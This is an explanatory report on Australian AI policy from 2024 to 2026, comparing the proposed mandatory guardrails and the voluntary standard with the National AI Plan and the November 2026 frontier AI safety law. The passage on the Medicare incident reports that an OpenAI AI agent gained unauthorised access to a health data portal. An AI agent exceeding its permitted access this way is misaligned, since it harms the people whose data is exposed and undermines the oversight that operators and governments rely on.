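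The tenth guardrail was conformity assessment in the proposed law, but in the voluntary standard it says that organisations should engage their stakeholders and evaluate their needs, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The two lists are easy to confuse. SEN News' *Mandatory Guardrails For High Risk AI Proposed By Australian Government* gave stakeholder engagement as the tenth mandatory guardrail, apparently by mistake.

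Conformity assessment and stakeholder engagement would find different faults in the lending software. An assessor could measure how often the model wrongly rejects women or older applicants, and the software company would have to fix any failure before selling the software. The lender might learn from financial counsellors and casual workers that the model treats irregular pay as a sign of unreliability, which nobody had thought to test. The voluntary version is also closer to a 2023 ATSE recommendation that representatives of affected people should help to judge a system's real-world outcomes. But ATSE wanted their judgement to help determine the system's official risk category, whereas the standard lets the organisation ignore what they say.

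The proposed law and the voluntary standard differ in effect even where their wording is identical. Both lists include keeping records that let third parties assess compliance. The law would have required organisations to give those records to the authorities on request, but under the voluntary standard nobody has a right to see them. A lender following the standard can also ask the software company about its training data, but the company can refuse. A large bank could make the information a condition of the contract, while a small lender would probably have to accept the refusal or buy elsewhere.

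A voluntary standard works best where good practice also benefits the business. A lender loses money when it turns away reliable borrowers, so it has some reason to check its software. But suppose 500 of its 10,000 applicants are recent migrants, and the software wrongly rejects 50 of them. Those 50 are a tenth of the migrants but only 0.5 per cent of all applicants, so looking for the fault may cost the lender more than the lost business. A legal duty to test would be most useful in cases like this, because the people harmed account for little of the lender's business.

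The 2023 submissions had led the Department to a similar conclusion about an earlier voluntary scheme, Australia's AI Ethics Principles. The new standard is more practical than a set of principles, so it might work better for businesses that want to behave well but do not know how, though it does nothing about businesses that are unwilling.

ATSE called the voluntary standard "a prudent step" on the assumption that legislation was coming. If no law followed, the standard would still be useful to a lender willing to follow it, and nothing in ATSE's reasoning suggests that it would want the guidance withdrawn. But ATSE did not say that the standard would be enough on its own. It set no deadline for legislation and did not say what the government should do if legislation stalled. ATSE supported the standard as a temporary measure, so a government could not fairly cite its praise to justify relying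 on voluntary guidance permanently.

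## What became of the proposals, 2025 to 2026

The government did not legislate the guardrails in the year after the consultation closed. In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, to which ATSE had made a submission that May, had recommended a dedicated law on high-risk AI for the whole economy, the most far-reaching of the Department's three options. Labor won the election of May 2025, and Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as the minister responsible for industry and science.

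### The Productivity Commission's advice and the October guidance

In its August 2025 interim report on data and digital technology, the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails. The Commission argued that existing laws could deal with many of the harms AI might cause, and it wanted the government to finish checking those laws for gaps. It said the government should then try to close any gap with a rule that applied to every technology, and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The Commission expected AI to add more than $116 billion to the economy over ten years and worried that poorly designed regulation would put some of that at risk.

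Reviewing existing laws first makes sense for an employer that uses a CV scanner. Discrimination law already forbids rejecting women because of their sex, whatever tool the employer uses. A review might find that the law lacked only a duty to tell applicants about the software. The approach works less well for the company that built the scanner, which may fall outside all the laws under review. The pause also had no fixed end date, since it would last until the reviews were complete.

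In October 2025 the Department's National AI Centre published *Guidance for AI Adoption*, the successor to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It reduced the ten voluntary guardrails to six practices: deciding who is accountable, understanding a system's impacts, managing its risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring, and keeping people in control. A small business will find six headings easier to follow than ten, but record keeping and data governance lost their own headings. The guidance also no longer matched the list of proposed legal duties, so a lender following it was not preparing for a known proposal, as it had been under the 2024 standard, and could not tell what law, if any, would come next.

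### The National AI Plan

The government abandoned the mandatory guardrails when it published its *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) on 2 December 2025. Under the plan, established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Each regulator would stay responsible for AI harms in its own field, and the government would introduce targeted laws where it found a need.

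The government preferred to rely on existing laws and regulators because, it said, most of those laws apply regardless of the technology involved and the regulators already know their sectors. It also thought this approach would be flexible enough to keep up with AI. Businesses were often unsure who would be liable if an AI system went wrong, so the government proposed to explain to them how current law applied. Companies had also announced plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than $100 billion, and the government wanted policies that would attract such investment.

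The plan's best evidence for relying on existing law was a Treasury review of consumer law, which found that Australians have the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones. Other reviews, of healthcare and medical software, were under way, and the government was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

The Treasury finding barely addresses the Department's 2024 argument that existing laws mostly take effect after the harm. Fifteen months after the Department proposed duties that would apply before anyone sold a product, the government said it would monitor AI and "respond to challenges as they arise".

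The government relied on a new AI Safety Institute, announced on 25 November, for monitoring. It pledged $29.9 million to set up the institute in 2026, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. Ayres said in a release from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) that the institute would provide the ability to assess the risks "dynamically over time".

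The institute would study both "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and the way a company builds and trains it, and "downstream" harms to people from the system's use. It might, for example, find that a language model invents refund rules and warn the consumer regulator that retailers were using the model in their chatbots. The regulator would then decide what to do. The institute's role was to test, advise and share information, so only the existing regulators could have acted against a developer that ignored its findings.

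Joseph Mitchell, assistant secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, said the institute had an important role in holding technology companies accountable. An academic whom Canberra Daily identified as Professor Davis called the plan's consumer protections essential, because most Australians did not know how often algorithms shaped the prices, loans and services they were offered. Davis said people might not know a company had collected their data, let alone used it to deny them a service. This is a good argument for both consumer protection and the sixth of the 2024 guardrails, which would have required a lender to tell applicants when it used AI to decide on their loans.

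The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), dated April, finally answered the Senate committee that had recommended an AI law. It repeated that established laws would remain the foundation.

### ATSE's response to the plan

ATSE replied on the day the government published the plan. *National AI Plan a starting point for sovereign capability; decisive action needed* (2025) welcomed the AI Safety Institute but criticised the government for committing too little money to Australian skills and new AI industries. It did not mention the mandatory guardrails, which ATSE had called an important first step in September 2024.

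ATSE mainly wanted sovereign AI, by which it meant Australian tools trained on Australian data in Australian-owned facilities. Kylie Walker said that investing in these could raise Australia's gross domestic product by up to 8 per cent over the next decade. In an economy of about $2.8 trillion, 8 per cent is roughly $220 billion, close to the $200 billion a year she had cited in 2024, but the earlier figure was for greater adoption of AI in general. If most of the gain comes from using AI, businesses might get much of it from foreign models, and the case for paying to build Australian ones would need other support, such as the loss of talented people to other countries, which ATSE also cited.

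ATSE based its requests on two of its own reports. It said two measures matched *Unleashing Growth*, its blueprint for AI investment: the safety institute and a commitment to invest $1 billion in digital technologies through the National Reconstruction Fund, a government investment body. *Made in Australia* had set out the value of government-held data, and ATSE welcomed the promise to open more of it to AI projects. It also approved of a new round of AI research funding and the government's expectations for energy and water use in data centres. Of these measures, only the safety institute dealt directly with the safety of AI models.

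ATSE's welcome of the safety institute suggests that its priorities had changed. In 2024 Walker had presented robust safeguards as a condition for the economic gains. In December 2025 ATSE attributed the gains to investment and complained that a lack of money was the obstacle. The welcome is weak evidence that ATSE had changed its mind about the guardrails, because an organisation can support a safety institute and still want binding duties.

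### The turn of 2026

The government began to move back towards legislation in July 2026, at first for reasons largely unrelated to the guardrails. On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* (2026) described the speech as a signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. Albanese set up an Office of AI in his department to draft the standards and expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

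The July standards were mostly about resources and sovereignty. They would regulate the energy use of data centres and require AI companies to compensate Australian creators. In *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), Baker McKenzie expected operators of large data centres to face significant requirements on both water and energy. Ayres said in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* that the standards would help to keep AI investments "on Australia's terms". The standards were closer to ATSE's argument for sovereign AI than to the Department's 2024 case for regulating high-risk uses.

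In September OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Albanese called the incident's direct effects minor, and the government ordered a rapid review. A parliamentary committee on AI, which had begun work in August, wrote to Albanese on 12 October, before issuing its final report. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

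On 10 November Albanese announced a law that would set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. A new regulator would enforce the duties with significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also listed risk assessments and continuing disclosure of each company's safety and security framework among the duties.

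Officials said in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. That is a larger job than the one the government gave it in 2025, because an evaluator named in a licensing or safety regime has to keep up with every company the law covers, while an adviser can choose which models to test. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the work. The Department had worried about the same shortage in 2024, when it left open who would assess compliance with the guardrails.

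On the same day, the government released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Some of the recommendations committed the government only to considering a change, including mandatory reporting of incidents and of misaligned behaviour (conduct by a model that goes against its developers' intentions). Albanese had already gone further by promising compulsory notification of incidents.

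Reform of the criminal law is less certain. The review suggested an offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Criminal offences usually require a person who intended the harm or knew of the risk, and there may be no such person when an AI agent acts unexpectedly. The proposed offence would avoid this problem because liability would depend on the company's precautions. Tony Burke, the Minister for Cybersecurity and Home Affairs, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable, and the new safety standards could help.

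The parliamentary committee published its final report later in November. It made more than 40 recommendations, including a new safety regulator and payments for copyright holders, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee also wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. This would benefit Australian researchers and companies, and partly meet ATSE's request for infrastructure a year earlier.

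### The two plans compared

| | Proposals of September 2024 | Plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those building high-risk AI or general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Deployers covered | Those using high-risk AI to provide a product or service | Only frontier AI companies that deploy their own models |
| Testing | By the developer, plus a conformity assessment by an assessor not yet chosen | Independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute |
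| Security | Secure storage of data, as part of the data guardrail | Security controls throughout development and deployment |
| Incident reports | From deployer to developer | From developer to government |
| People affected by AI | Notice that AI is in use, and a way to complain | Not among the reported duties |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators, with an AI regulator under a standalone Act | A new AI safety regulator |

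The 2026 plan covers far fewer companies than the 2024 proposals, which would have applied to a small software company that sells a credit-scoring model to lenders. Such a company is plainly not a frontier AI company. The boundary is less clear for a firm that further trains a powerful open model, or for a foreign developer with no office in Australia whose model Australians download. The Department asked in 2024 whether to define the most capable models by the computation used to train them, and the drafters of the new law will need a test of this kind.

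For the companies it does cover, the new plan is in some ways stricter. The 2024 proposals might have let a developer assess itself, whereas the new plan requires independent evaluation. The duty to report incidents also differs, which matters for the Medicare case. The Department's eighth guardrail would have had deployers report problems to the developer. That helps when a lender notices a faulty credit model, but not when the developer already knows about an incident and the government does not. Even if Parliament had passed the guardrails as drafted, the eighth would not have made OpenAI notify the government.

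Several of the 2024 duties survive only in part. Risk assessments recur, and a published safety framework could partly serve the purpose of the accountability guardrail. The data guardrail now mainly concerns security, since neither Xinhua nor White reported any duty to check training data for bias. This fits the plan's purpose, because the government was responding to an AI agent that had entered a system without permission, and testing a model on different groups of job applicants would not have prevented that.

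Legally, the plan resembles a small version of the standalone AI Act, with its own regulator and duties that bind developers directly. It avoids most of the overlap that ASIC warned about in 2024, because the new regulator would supervise the companies that build frontier models while ASIC continued to supervise the banks that use them. Separating evaluation from enforcement creates a different problem, because the institute is part of the Department, which also promotes investment in AI. The regulator will need to be able to act on an unwelcome test result without the Department's agreement.

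Deployers in high-risk settings would have no new duties under the November plan unless they were frontier AI companies. Their obligations depend on existing law and on a separate set of priorities that the government released on 20 July 2026. The Attorney-General's Department listed a legislated digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to build in safety by design, along with consultation on privacy reform and work on AI safety in the workplace. The government would also examine options in consumer law for risks such as surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses data about customers to set their prices.

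Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* listed a framework for automated decision-making as a fifth priority. If it applied to business, the framework could replace some of what the guardrails would have given people, such as notice and human oversight. But the framework the government had described in the National AI Plan was for its own decisions about public services. If the July version has the same scope, it would help someone whom an automated system wrongly refuses a benefit, but not the woman whose job application a CV scanner rejects.
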